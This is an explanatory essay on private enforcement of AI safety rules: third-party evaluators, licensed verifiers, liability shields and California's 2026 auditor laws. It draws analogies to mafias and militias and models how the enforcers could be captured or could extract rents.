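# Private enforcement of AI safety rules and the risk of capture by the enforcers

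## Who enforces AI safety rules privately, and what capture means

Private enforcement means that a party outside the state checks for, judges or punishes breaches of a rule. In AI safety, the rules are laws, technical standards and companies' public promises, and the private enforcers range from nonprofit testing groups to insurers and people who sue. Governments rely on them largely because few officials can examine an advanced AI system themselves. This arrangement can go wrong if the companies being examined make the enforcer lenient, or if the enforcer uses its position to extract money and political influence.

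A 2026 examination of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, shows how hard it can be to say who has power over whom. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, examined the company from 12 August to 29 October. Anthropic gave METR data on training and computing power, results from unreleased models and interviews with staff, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure might be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The finding was awkward for Anthropic, which was preparing to list its shares and whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the industry to slow down, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development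 Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). But Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

Anthropic decided whether to give METR access and how much of the evidence readers saw. METR decided what to conclude, and it had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended on the missing material. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. Both reasons may be sincere, but outsiders cannot test them and must rely on METR's judgement.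 METR could publish an unwelcome number, but it could not fine Anthropic or block a model's release.

### The four powers of an enforcer

Enforcement consists of the powers to detect a breach, judge whether the facts amount to one, punish the offender, and deny the offender access to a market. A private party may hold any of these four powers without the others.

Detection depends on access and time, and the company under examination usually controls both. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days with the Astra model before its public release. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports, from SecureBio's own disclosure, that the group narrowed the scope of its work and then got four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators' working conditions, an independent evaluation often needs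 20 business days or more. Evaluators can find some problems in four days, but that is a poor basis for saying that there are none.

An enforcer needs a standard to judge companies against, and standards for AI safety are underdeveloped. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing", because companies do not make structured, standardized claims about risk that an outsider could confirm or refute, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. An enforcer that judges anyway is using its own discretion, so a company can dispute any verdict it dislikes, and an enforcer with real authority could choose whatever test suited it.

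The only punishment most evaluators can impose today is bad publicity. Someone who sues can win damages, but a court, which is part of the state, awards them.

Denial of market access, unlike punishment, affects developers before anyone has done wrong. If a developer may not sell a model until a verifier approves it, a slow verifier costs the developer money even if it eventually approves the model. For AI, this power is still mostly a proposal. In *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, Hadfield and Freedman suggest that governments require approval from a licensed verifier before a developer can enter their markets. The verifier could be licensed by another jurisdiction in a trusted network. Gillian Hadfield is a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, an organisation that works on AI governance. Both advocate the system they describe.

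### Who the enforcers are

Hadfield and Freedman favour a regulatory market, in which a government designates or licenses independent verification organizations (IVOs) to assess AI systems. The government sets the outcomes it wants, for example on biological risk or child safety. Several IVOs compete for licences, which the government can withdraw, and they design and run the tests themselves. The nearest current example is in California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law in September 2026 that sets standards for IVOs.

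Embedded evaluators work inside a company, with access to some of its internal systems. Six METR employees began doing so at Anthropic in October 2026, with company hardware and office space, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Embedded evaluators can detect problems and, to some extent, judge them. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company wants them because it cannot publish everything that bears on safety, since some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. It instead shows the material to outsiders, who then publish reasoned conclusions. McCandlish describes the study of Anthropic's pace as a separate project that came before METR's embedded work.

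Insurers could enforce safety rules by charging careless developers more or refusing to cover them. Hadfield and Freedman expect insurers to offer lower premiums to developers that have passed verification, but they say insurers cannot price AI risk until the law is clear about who pays for harm. Insurance is therefore less developed than evaluation as a form of enforcement, and it depends on the state acting first.

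Private litigants are already suing. *AI Roundup 144*, a November 2025 newsletter, counted seven lawsuits in California claiming that ChatGPT encouraged conversations that led to suicides and harmful delusions. Someone who sues must normally have suffered the harm, but a bounty hunter can earn a reward for proving someone else's offence without having been harmed. Under one proposal, the fine-insured bounty, the offender's fine goes to whoever proves the offence, and compulsory insurance guarantees that the fine can be paid.

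Litigation and verification also affect each other. Hadfield and Freedman describe an Ohio bill under which a developer that submits to a licensed IVO would be presumed to have exercised reasonable care unless a claimant rebuts that presumption. The verifier would therefore supply protection in court as well as an opinion, and developers would pay for that protection whether or not the tests were any good.

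Finally, AI developers set conditions for others. When a model proves very capable at hacking or biology, its developer may make it refuse certain tasks for the general public, as NPR explains. The developer then enforces rules on its customers by denying them access, and it can be subject to enforcement by others at the same time.

### Why states delegate

The usual explanation for private enforcement is that governments lack expertise. Hadfield and Freedman describe a "technical deficit", meaning that the people who understand AI best are mostly building and selling it, and much of what they know is proprietary. An official who wants AI to be safe has trouble writing a test for safety that a model can pass or fail. Regulators also work in cycles of years, while AI companies work in cycles of weeks or months. American finance offers a precedent for delegating under such conditions. The Financial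 Industry Regulatory Authority, a private nonprofit, regulates thousands of brokerage firms under the supervision of a public agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission.

Cost also matters. Guidelines by Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, and his colleagues list the expertise a proper evaluation may require, including privacy, mental health, cybersecurity and physical safety, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. A state that did everything in-house would have to employ experts in all these fields, competing with AI companies for many of them. It would also need computing power. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but it discloses on its website that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens (the units in which developers meter the use of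 their models).

Each of these reasons is weaker than it first looks. Expertise is also scarce outside government. Anka Reuel, a doctoral candidate at Stanford who studies AI evaluation, told NPR that people have yet to work out how to evaluate even the simplest AI systems effectively. A private evaluator can work only as fast as its access allows, and SecureBio had its four days because OpenAI granted them. Technical skill also cannot settle how much risk a society should accept. Hadfield and Freedman leave that choice to government, along with liability law and the licensing of verifiers, and note that public authority backs all the private regulators they admire.

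If a state delegates enforcement because few people can do the work, the same scarcity will later make it hard to replace the enforcers it chose.

### Capture of the enforcer and capture by the enforcer

The term "regulatory capture" comes from the study of public regulators. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, define it as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and that industry influence on policymakers brought about. By this definition, it is not capture when a company persuades officials to adopt a good rule, or when officials devise a bad rule on their own. In the classic account, which the economist George Stigler published in 1971, established firms want strict rules such as licensing because these keep newcomers out. Later scholars added the opposite case, in which firms obtain weak rules or weak enforcement. Most of the policy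 experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed in early 2024 were worried about this second case.

In this framework, private regulators act as go-betweens. A company influences the private regulator, which then influences policymakers. But a private enforcer also has its own interests, so two terms are useful.

Capture of the enforcer means that the enforcer comes to serve the companies it checks, usually by being lax. This can happen without a bribe, because an evaluator that depends on a company for its next contract, or for access to its next unreleased model, has a reason to soften its findings. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind the state's new laws on AI auditors, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators say to her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the nonprofit AI Futures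 Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". Both want legal requirements for evaluation, and Bauer-Kahan was relaying what unnamed people had told her, so a reader might discount their testimony a little. METR's statement about itself is harder to discount. The group disclosed that its work with non-public models and its free use of companies' products "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship" with them. Evaluators can also have other business with the companies they check. When Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, Accenture had a separate business arrangement to promote Anthropic's tools to other firms.

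All of this is evidence of pressure, but it does not prove that any evaluator has given in to it. METR's finding about Anthropic's speed is at least one case of an evaluator publishing something its host might have preferred to keep quiet.

Capture by the enforcer is the reverse case, in which the enforcer uses its position to extract payments or to bend rules and politics in its own favour. These payments are rents, meaning income above what is needed to get the service supplied, which the enforcer earns because the payer has no good alternative. Suppose a verifier would assess a model for $2 million, which would cover its staff, its computing and an ordinary profit. If the developer cannot sell without a certificate and no one else is qualified to issue one, the developer will pay any fee smaller than its loss from staying off the market. At a fee of $10 million, the rent is $8 million.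 A competent rival offering to do the work for $3 million would reduce the rent to at most $1 million.

In September 2026, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in favour of standards for independent evaluators. According to Jefferson Public Radio, they asked AI companies to rely on evaluators with full editorial control and to admit several evaluation groups, each with the same access as the company's own safety staff. Some of the signatories would gain work and standing if companies agreed. Under Wei and colleagues' two-part test, this is influence without capture, because the requests plausibly serve the public and more evaluators would mean more competition. The same kind of letter would deserve more suspicion if a law required every developer to buy an evaluation and the signatories were asking for stricter entry requirements for new evaluators.

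Most evaluators in 2026 are too weak to extract much in rents from anyone. A designer should still consider rents while dealing with laxity, because a cure for laxity can create the conditions for rents.

Under an arrangement known as client-pays, a developer chooses and pays its own checker. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington think tank, compares this to the bond-rating business before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers of bonds could in effect shop for the rating they wanted. She would have companies and governments pool money to pay evaluators, an idea Anthropic has also endorsed, according to Jefferson Public Radio. If the pool assigned each developer a verifier and paid it from a compulsory levy, the verifier would no longer have to be lenient to keep the developer's business. But the developer's freedom to switch also keeps the verifier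 from doubling its fee, ordering needless tests or taking six months over a two-month job. The pool would remove that restraint too, and its managers, who would be spending other people's money, may not argue much about price.

A pool can still be the right choice if somebody takes over the job of watching fees and delays, but designers can forget to assign that job. Hadfield and Freedman would have a government revoke an IVO's licence for a misleading plan, compromised independence or obsolete methods, but they do not list overcharging. They do want several IVOs to compete for each kind of claim, which would hold fees down if enough qualified organisations came forward. It is doubtful that enough would, because expertise is so scarce.

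### The position in December 2026

Private enforcement of AI safety still depends mainly on promises, and under the voluntary arrangements Anthropic and OpenAI choose who examines them. In September Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. In private talks, however, both companies then sought significant control over publication, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. On 29 September executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary White House accord, agreeing among other things to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. NPR reported at the time that no law required third-party evaluation; the European Union's AI Act recommends it to large developers but does not require it. California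 has gone somewhat further. Besides the standards for IVOs, Newsom signed a law that creates a registry of evaluators. He also asked a group of experts to advise by November on whether the state should require evaluators inside the companies that develop the most powerful systems, and whether it should define an adequate audit.

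## How displacing a worse actor wins acceptance and creates rents

People usually accept a private enforcer because it is better than their outside option, meaning whatever they would face if they refused it. When the outside option is terrible, an enforcer can charge a lot and still be welcome. Suppose a group drives thieves out of a district and asks for a monthly payment. Residents who used to lose more than that to the thieves will pay and feel grateful. A few years later, the thieves are long gone, the payment is the residents' largest remaining burden, and they would now like to escape the group itself. The group benefits if residents keep worrying about thieves and if nobody else offers to guard the district for less.

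Most of the theory behind this pattern comes from studies of warlords and mafias, and the evidence comes from armed groups in Brazil, Colombia and Congo. Parts of the pattern depend on weapons, which AI verifiers do not have. The rest depends on prices and alternatives, and could apply to any enforcer that people cannot easily do without.

### Settled thieves and sellers of protection

In China in the 1920s, the warlord Feng Yu-hsiang taxed his subjects heavily and pocketed much of the money, yet most of them apparently preferred him to the roving bandits his army suppressed. The economist Mancur Olson developed a theory to explain this preference in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993). People have little reason to produce anything when roving bandits take whatever they find. A "stationary bandit", Olson's term for one who settles down, can collect more over the years by taking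 only a share and keeping other thieves out. People then work and save because they know what they will keep, and the bandit has more to tax.

He even profits from providing public goods such as a peaceful order. If he collects a third of any rise in his territory's income, he will keep spending until the last dollar adds only three dollars to that income and so returns just one dollar to him. His subjects would gain from further spending, but he would not. He also raises taxes to whatever rate brings in the most revenue. Because the same self-interest explains both the protection and the high taxes, an enforcer's good conduct at the start is poor evidence of how it will behave once it is secure.

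This restraint lasts only while the ruler expects to stay in power. A ruler who looks no further than next year gains by seizing any asset worth more than the tax it would yield by then, which makes him a roving bandit again. His subjects cannot count on getting rid of him, because each rebel would bear the full risk and receive a tiny share of the benefit. Rulers can therefore survive while imposing great suffering, and when one falls, another stationary bandit often takes his place.

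The economist Tyler Cowen objected in Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) that Olson treats the ruler as something close to a profit-maximizer, which Stalin and Mao were not. The objection also applies to much milder enforcers, because one that wants influence or believes it has a mission may not stop where a profit-maximizer would.

Olson's ruler would be happy for his subjects to trust one another, because their trade raises his revenue, but a seller of protection may prefer that they don't. In *Sicilian Mafia*, the sociologist Diego Gambetta (1993) treats the mafia as an industry that produces, promotes and sells private protection. His chapter *Mafia* (2000) explains how such a business can survive for more than a century where people trust neither the law nor each other.

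His best illustration is a coachman in Naples who complained in 1863 that he had just bought a useless horse. A member of the camorra, the local counterpart of the mafia, used to oversee the horse market and took a tip from both buyer and seller. He was now in jail, and the coachman missed him badly. The buyer's tip paid for protection against fraud, while the seller's may have bought a reputation for honesty and a customer steered away from other sellers.

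Guaranteeing every seller would have made the whole market work better, but Gambetta gives several reasons why the protector would not do it. Sellers could have enjoyed the general trust without paying for it, and one man could not have checked every sale. Buyers might also have begun to trust the sellers directly and stopped needing him. The coachman also remembered that the same man had once helped him sell a blind horse as a sound one. Gambetta suggests that such a sale reminds everybody what happens without protection, and that the mafioso has an interest in "regulated injections of distrust". He offers this as one interpretation among others. A single coachman's story cannot show that anyone spread distrust deliberately, but anyone who sells assurance has an incentive to do so.

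Customers' willingness to pay for protection also doesn't show that they benefit as a group. Bandiera's *Private States and the Enforcement of Property Rights* models the Sicilian landowners who first bought the mafia's protection against bandits. Each owner who paid sent the thieves on to a neighbour's land, so paying made sense for every owner individually, even if it left landowners as a class worse off.

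### What an enforcer can charge

The numbers in this example are invented. Ten clients each lose 100 a year to a worse actor. An enforcer stops the losses, and serving one client costs it 20 a year. A rival could do the job equally well, but would have to spend 300 a year on staff and equipment regardless of how many clients it had. Let L be the yearly loss per client under the worse actor, c the yearly cost of serving one client, K the rival's yearly fixed cost and n the number of clients. Then:

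highest fee clients accept = the smaller of L and c + K/n

Clients will not pay more than L, because putting up with the worse actor would be cheaper. They will also not pay more than c + K/n, because above that fee a rival could take over all the clients at a lower price and still cover its costs. Here c + K/n is 20 + 300/10, or 50, so the enforcer can charge 50 and earn a rent of 30 on each client. If the law bars rivals, only L limits the fee, so the fee rises to 100 and the rent to 80. The clients are then no better off than they were under the worse actor, although none of them would gain by leaving.

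| Situation | Highest fee | Rent per client |
|---|---|---|
| A rival could win all ten clients | 50 | 30 |
| A rival could win only five clients | 80 | 60 |
| The law bars rivals | 100 | 80 |
| The law bars rivals, but clients expect to lose only 40 without the enforcer | 40 | 20 |

The last row shows why an enforcer cares about the old threat. If the law bars rivals, the fee depends on the loss clients expect, which may differ from the loss they would suffer. An enforcer that persuades clients they would lose 200 can charge 200. If rivals are free to enter, the fee stays at 50, so exaggerating the threat earns the enforcer nothing extra. Anyone who wants honest reports about a threat therefore has a reason to keep the market open.

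These results assume that clients are alike, that the worse actor returns if they drop the enforcer, and that they can all move to a rival together. Olson doubts that large groups can coordinate such a move, and the table's second row shows what happens when only half of the clients switch. The results also assume that the rival expects to keep the clients it wins. If the enforcer can cut its fee as soon as a rival appears, the rival may never enter, and the fee can stay above 50.

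The most important assumption behind the rents above is that the enforcer paid for its staff training and equipment long ago and now spends only 20 per client. If it also had to spend 300 every year, a fee of 50 would only cover its costs and the rent would be zero. Barring rivals would then produce a rent of 50, not 80. A regulator worried about rents would need to see the enforcer's accounts, because the fee alone does not show which case applies.

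More enforcers would not necessarily mean more competition, because rivals can form a coalition and charge what a single enforcer would. *From Wild West to the Godfather* describes the Sicilian mafia, the Japanese yakuza and Russian gangs as coalitions of enforcers.

### Taxes and votes in Rio de Janeiro

Rio's militias are armed groups of mostly current and former police officers. They present themselves as protectors who free favelas, the city's poor informal neighbourhoods, from drug traffickers. César Maia, then the mayor, called them "a much smaller problem". *When Elections Empower Crime* (Pantaleão and Montini, 2025) reports that such groups began by killing petty criminals and drug users for local businesses, which paid them fees that soon became mandatory.

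A 2008 inquiry by the state legislature covered 119 communities. It found that the militias taxed households in 90% of them and businesses in 85%, and imposed a monopoly on cooking gas in 76%. In *Coercive brokers*, Pope and Sampaio (2024) report that militias also dominate the markets for transport, water, electricity, small loans and internet access.

The militias gained more than money. Hidalgo and Lessing (2014), in *Endogenous State Weakness*, a draft of work they later published, tested whether militias also turned territory into votes. They counted a polling station as under militia influence if it stood within a kilometre of a militia-controlled favela, which gave 244 affected stations and 1,012 unaffected ones. They tracked votes for candidates with a police, fire service or military background in the state elections of 1998, 2002 and 2006. The main comparison left out the city's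 Western Zone, because nobody knows exactly when the militias arrived there, and gave more weight to unaffected stations that resembled the affected ones.

Between 2002 and 2006, when militias were spreading through the rest of the city, these candidates' share rose by about 3 percentage points near militia favelas and by about 0.8 points elsewhere. The difference of 2.2 points is large relative to the typical 2002 share of about 3.5%. It ranged from 1.2 to 2.4 points when the researchers changed the weighting, the distance or the list of militia areas. They found no such difference between the two groups of polling stations from 1998 to 2002, before the expansion, so the favelas were probably not already shifting towards police candidates.

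The study cannot establish how the militias moved the votes. They may have threatened residents or kept other candidates out, and some residents may have voted out of gratitude. Hidalgo and Lessing doubt that gratitude explains much, because traffickers had never controlled most of the favelas that militias took over. Rio is therefore a weaker example of literal displacement, since in many places the militia's reputation as the lesser evil came from a threat elsewhere in the city.

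The militias used their political power to protect themselves. One militia leader chaired the state legislature's security committee, and politicians allied with militias took other posts that oversaw the police. After a militia tortured a group of journalists in 2008, the state turned against the militias and arrested hundreds of members, including elected officials, but they lost almost no territory. Pantaleão and Montini find that militia growth was strongly associated with who commanded the local police, though this does not establish which caused the other.

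RioOnWatch's *Rio de Janeiro's Militias and State Power, Part 1* reports research that found militias and drug traffickers were growing more alike. Traffickers had begun to impose militia-style practices, and militias had taken up the drug trade. Residents who accepted a militia to get rid of drug dealers could eventually end up with a militia that dealt drugs too.

### Colombia's paramilitaries and the politicians they helped

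Many of Colombia's paramilitary units formed to fight left-wing guerrillas. In 1997 they joined to form a national organisation, the AUC, and in 2001 its leaders signed a secret pact with politicians. In *The Monopoly of Violence*, Acemoglu, Robinson and Santos tested whether voting changed after 2001 in the areas with the most paramilitary violence. They measured the Senate vote for new "third parties", which often had links to the paramilitaries, in five elections from 1991 to 2006. They then compared the quarter of municipalities with the most paramilitary attacks per inhabitant between 1997 and 2001 with the rest.

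Third parties had averaged about 25% of the vote across the country before 2001. After that, their share rose by about 16 points more in the high-paramilitary municipalities than elsewhere. Controlling for differences such as poverty, land inequality and earlier political leanings cut the gap to between 8 and 12 points. Some of it may have an older cause, since the same estimates already show a gap of 2 or 3 points in the 1990s. The researchers are cautious about cause and effect. Voters in those places might have come to like the parties more, although there is plenty of testimony about threats, stuffed ballot boxes and confiscated identity cards.

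Evidence also came from the courts. By May 2009, 39 members of the legislature were under investigation for links with paramilitaries, another 36 were in detention and 11 had been found guilty. Together they made up almost a third of all legislators. Salvatore Mancuso, a paramilitary leader, said that in the areas his side controlled, "we were the ones collecting taxes, we delivered justice".

Acemoglu and colleagues use these facts to explain why a national government might leave such groups alone. A president who removes an armed group that delivers votes to him loses those votes, so he has the least reason to remove one where he would otherwise do badly at the polls. The data broadly fit this prediction. The explanation does not require a secret deal, and the researchers say they do not believe that President Álvaro Uribe had one. He even extradited 14 paramilitary leaders to the United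 States.

The guerrillas, who also controlled territory by force, had no comparable effect on elections. Hidalgo and Lessing suggest this is because a politician can be seen with a man who claims to defend public order, and such a man can run for office himself, while a rebel or a drug trafficker usually cannot. Being accepted as the lesser evil therefore gave the paramilitaries political benefits beyond what they could get by force.

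### What enforcers can see, and what happens when the state competes

Raúl Sánchez de la Sierra tested Olson's theory more directly in *On the Origins of the State* (2020), using village histories from eastern Congo. When the price of coltan, a bulky mineral, rose sharply, armed groups settled at the coltan mines, where they taxed output and provided protection. Because gold is easier to hide, when its price rose the groups settled in the villages where they could see miners spending their earnings, and set up taxes and administrations there. He also found that people were better off under a stationary bandit from a militia or the army, which supports Olson's claim that being taxed by one armed group can be better than the alternative.

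Expanding the state's presence does not always weaken private enforcers. In Medellín, Colombia's second city, gangs settle disputes and sell security in many neighbourhoods. In *Gang Rule* (2021), Blattman, Duncan, Lessing and Tobón report an experiment in which the city greatly increased its services in selected neighbourhoods for two years, but gang rule did not decline. They also studied blocks that ended up nearer to or farther from government services after the city redrew its internal borders. Over the following three decades, gangs governed more where the state was closer.

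Gang leaders suggested that they governed partly to keep residents loyal and the police away, which protected their drug business. When the state offered residents more, the gangs had a reason to do the same. An enforcer that depends on its fees might give up when a public competitor undercuts it, but one that uses enforcement to protect other income may fight to stay even if enforcement loses money.

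### Which of the conditions hold for AI verifiers

Because a verifier cannot threaten a developer with violence, its power over the developer would have to come from a law that requires its approval, a shortage of people able to do the work, secrets it has learned, or the cost of replacing it.

The law gives verifiers very little of this so far, since developers in the United States can still refuse an outside evaluation. In the example, L is what a developer expects to lose by having no verifier, which for now is mostly public embarrassment. Because L is small, a verifier can charge only a small fee, even if it has no rivals.

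Scarce expertise makes K large, but the scarcity cannot raise fees much while L is small. It would begin to matter if approval became compulsory.

Secret information currently gives verifiers some advantage over competitors but little power over developers. METR has seen the evidence that Anthropic redacted, which competing evaluators have not. But Anthropic decides which evaluators get access, and one that used a company's secrets to threaten it would have trouble getting access to another company. The Congo study suggests a subtler use of information. A verifier that can see launch plans and sales forecasts can work out what a month's delay would cost the developer, and so how much the developer would pay to avoid it.

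A developer that commissions a single outside test can easily switch evaluators. Switching is harder when the evaluators are embedded, because a replacement would have to learn the developer's internal systems. The developer can still end the arrangement unless a law requires one.

In Rio the same residents accepted the militia and paid it. With AI these roles would be split. The public and its legislators would accept a verifier because they fear careless developers, while the developers would pay the fee. Voters may not notice an excessive fee, or may enjoy seeing a rich company pay it, even if the same fee keeps small developers out of the market. (Some developers make a displacement argument of their own, that less careful companies would lead if they held back.)

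Olson's reason for restraint, that a ruler who taxes too heavily loses revenue, also applies poorly to verifiers. A verifier on a flat fee loses nothing when a delay costs the developer sales, provided the developer stays in business. Paying the verifier a share of the developer's revenue would give it a stake in working quickly, but also a reason to approve unsafe models.

Verifiers gain when people think AI is dangerous, because fear increases demand for their work. This isn't evidence that their warnings are false. Fire inspectors also have more work in towns with more fires. Gambetta's account suggests a better test, which is whether a verifier helps others judge safety without it. Publishing its methods makes a verifier easier to replace, whereas keeping them private leaves everybody dependent on its word, whatever its motives. While so few methods are settled, it can be hard to tell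 whether a verifier is reducing that dependence or maintaining it.

There is a good case that the whole pattern does not transfer to AI. The companies that build the most advanced models are few, rich and well organised, much closer to Olson's small groups that cooperate than to the residents of a favela. They could jointly pay for a rival verifier, or sue or lobby against an abusive one. For now, they also control evaluators' access to their models.

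Verifiers also cannot deliver votes, whereas the militias and paramilitaries gained their hold over politicians largely by controlling whom people voted for. A verifier would have to rely on officials' need for its advice to gain influence. That need could be considerable in a technical field, but the Brazilian and Colombian data do not measure it.

Researchers also chose to study Rio and Colombia because armed groups had already become powerful there, so these studies cannot show how often private enforcers go on to exploit the people who accepted them, and many probably never do. For AI, the studies are more useful for understanding what makes exploitation possible than for predicting it. The record of licensed inspectors in ordinary industries is a closer comparison.

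The fee calculation is the easiest part to apply to AI because it involves no violence. If a legislature made a certificate compulsory for selling an advanced model, L would jump from some embarrassment to all the profit the developer expected from the model, and only competition or a rule on fees would hold the price down. A nonprofit verifier might not want the money, but it could use the same position to demand more access, more time or more say over how the company is run. Some of those demands would be good for safety, but a developer that could not sell without the certificate would have little choice but to accept the others too.

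## Licensing private verifiers of AI safety

California does not require developers of advanced AI models to hire a verifier, but in November 2026 its governor asked the legislature to make them do so. Any licensing scheme has to give developers a reason to use the licensed verifiers. A government can require developers to use one, offer protection from lawsuits to those that do, or publish a list of approved verifiers and let developers decide. That choice largely determines how much a developer could lose by going without a verifier, and therefore how large a rent a verifier could earn.

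### Hadfield and Clark's regulatory market

Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, first proposed regulatory markets for AI in a paper released in December 2019. In their current version, *Regulatory Markets* (2026), the government sets outcomes, either as numbers, such as how often a bank's software approves fraudulent transactions, or as principles, such as a reasonably low rate of accidents among self-driving cars. Private regulators apply for licences by showing that their methods achieve these outcomes, and the government audits them. Companies must then buy the services of a licensed regulator, which can write detailed requirements, monitor the company and, unlike today's AI evaluators, penalise it for breaches.

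Hadfield and Clark want to split the work this way because they see a "democratic deficit" as well as a technical one. Governments that cannot write technical rules for AI tend to hand the job to standards bodies, where industry decides how much risk to accept for how much benefit. Hadfield and Clark also expect competition to give private regulators a reason to invest in better tools, which they doubt the public sector would develop. A private regulator that supervised banks, for example, might build software that automatically samples their transactions.

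Because companies would have to buy a private regulator's services, only competition would hold fees down, and Hadfield and Clark make governments responsible for promoting it. They also expect private regulators to work across borders, either licensed by each government or relying on governments to recognise one another's tests. Working across borders would spread a regulator's fixed costs over more clients. International recognition would help less with the most advanced models because so few companies in the world build them.

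When regulators compete for clients, a company may choose a lenient one. The government's audits are supposed to prevent this by exposing regulators that fail to deliver the required outcomes. That could work well for bank fraud, which happens often enough to measure, but it would work badly for rare disasters. Suppose each client of a careful regulator has a 1% chance of a serious accident every year, and each client of a lax regulator has a 5% chance. If both regulators have three clients, the lax one has about a 21% chance of going ten years without an accident, and the careful one has about a 26% chance of having at least one. A government that judged them only by results could easily revoke the wrong licence.

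Hadfield and Clark concede that regulatory markets will not always work or be appropriate. These markets seem best suited to areas such as hiring or banking, where there are many companies to regulate and failures are frequent enough to measure. The most advanced AI models are a harder case because fewer companies develop them and their failures are less frequent, which makes them harder to measure.

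### Ball's offer of legal protection

Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that a government authorise private bodies to check whether developers meet a heightened standard of care. Ball was then a fellow at several policy organisations, including Fathom. Developers could choose whether to take part, and those that passed would gain protection from tort liability (civil claims for harm) when customers misuse their models. If a criminal used a certified developer's model to commit fraud, for instance, the victims could not recover their losses from the developer. The protection would not cover claims under civil rights or consumer protection laws, though Ball would allow a government to add a subject such as algorithmic bias, together with matching protection.

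Ball would certify whole companies instead of individual models, because developers update their models almost weekly and any legal definition of an advanced model soon goes out of date. The private body would examine a company's research practices, internal procedures, and models used only inside the company. This makes sense for safety, but it would also make a verifier as hard to replace as an embedded evaluator. Ball also suggests that a public or private intermediary could pass safety information between developers that might break antitrust law by sharing it directly. If one private body became the main channel for this information, developers would have another reason to stay with it.

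Under Ball's scheme, a developer can decline certification and remain subject to ordinary tort law, so it will pay no more for a certificate than the legal protection is worth.

But the protection is worth most to the developers that expect to lose the most in court. Suppose a careful developer expects to pay $5 million a year in damages over misuse and a careless one $50 million. The careless developer would pay up to ten times as much for a certificate and would particularly value a verifier that required few changes. A verifier with no competitors could therefore earn its largest rents by certifying the worst developers. Competition would reduce the rents, but verifiers might compete by lowering their standards.

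Ball anticipates a "race to the bottom" and includes safeguards against one, with the government overseeing the private bodies. He also argues for authorising several bodies, so that they can compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance. Government oversight has to be the main safeguard, because neither the developer nor its verifier loses much from a certificate that is too easy to get. The loss would fall on people harmed by misuse, who have no say in which verifier the developer picks.

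### The liability shield that California dropped

California considered a law much like Ball's proposal. Early versions of SB 813, a bill by state senator Jerry McNerney that Fathom sponsored, would have let the state's Attorney General designate private certifiers for renewable three-year terms. According to the bill's history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), applicants would have had to submit a plan for dealing with risks such as cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and models that escape human control. Once designated, a certifier would have had to withdraw certification from any model that stopped meeting its requirements, and report every year to the Attorney General and the legislature. A later draft would have required the Attorney General to set conflict-of-interest rules and minimum requirements for the plans.

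The legal reward for certification shrank over successive drafts of the bill. At first, certification was an affirmative defence, which a developer could use to defeat a claim for personal injury or property damage. A later draft replaced it with a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, like the one in the Ohio bill. By June 2026, the bill offered no such protection. At that stage, it would have created a seven-member commission to write safety standards, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) explains. The legislature later removed the commission and gave its work to the Government Operations Agency, part of the state administration.

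Under SB 813 as passed, the fact that a developer has had an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. Articles from before September 2026 that describe SB 813 as a liability shield or a failed bill are out of date.

To see how these changes affect possible rents, suppose a developer expects to pay $50 million a year in damages, spread over many similar cases, and an audit costs the verifier $2 million. The shares of cases won are illustrative guesses.

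| Legal effect of the audit | Saving to the developer | Largest possible rent |
|---|---|---|
| Defeats every claim | $50 million | $48 million |
| Defeats half of the claims | $25 million | $23 million |
| Defeats one claim in twenty | $2.5 million | $0.5 million |

Nobody yet knows how much an audit will help a developer under the final wording, which refers to whether an audit took place and not to its result. A developer could offer the audit as evidence of care, but a claimant could also use it against a developer that ignored its findings. In a note on Mondaq, a legal news site, a law firm calls the meaning unclear but suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. The firm also advises developers to record why they did or didn't have an audit, and investors to ask about audits before they buy into a company. Such advice could create demand for verifiers even without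 a legal requirement.

### California's two laws on AI auditors

Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and a companion bill, AB 1405, on 9 September 2026. SB 813 allows qualified auditors to apply to become IVOs. From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 will make it illegal to offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit is one that examines the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law.

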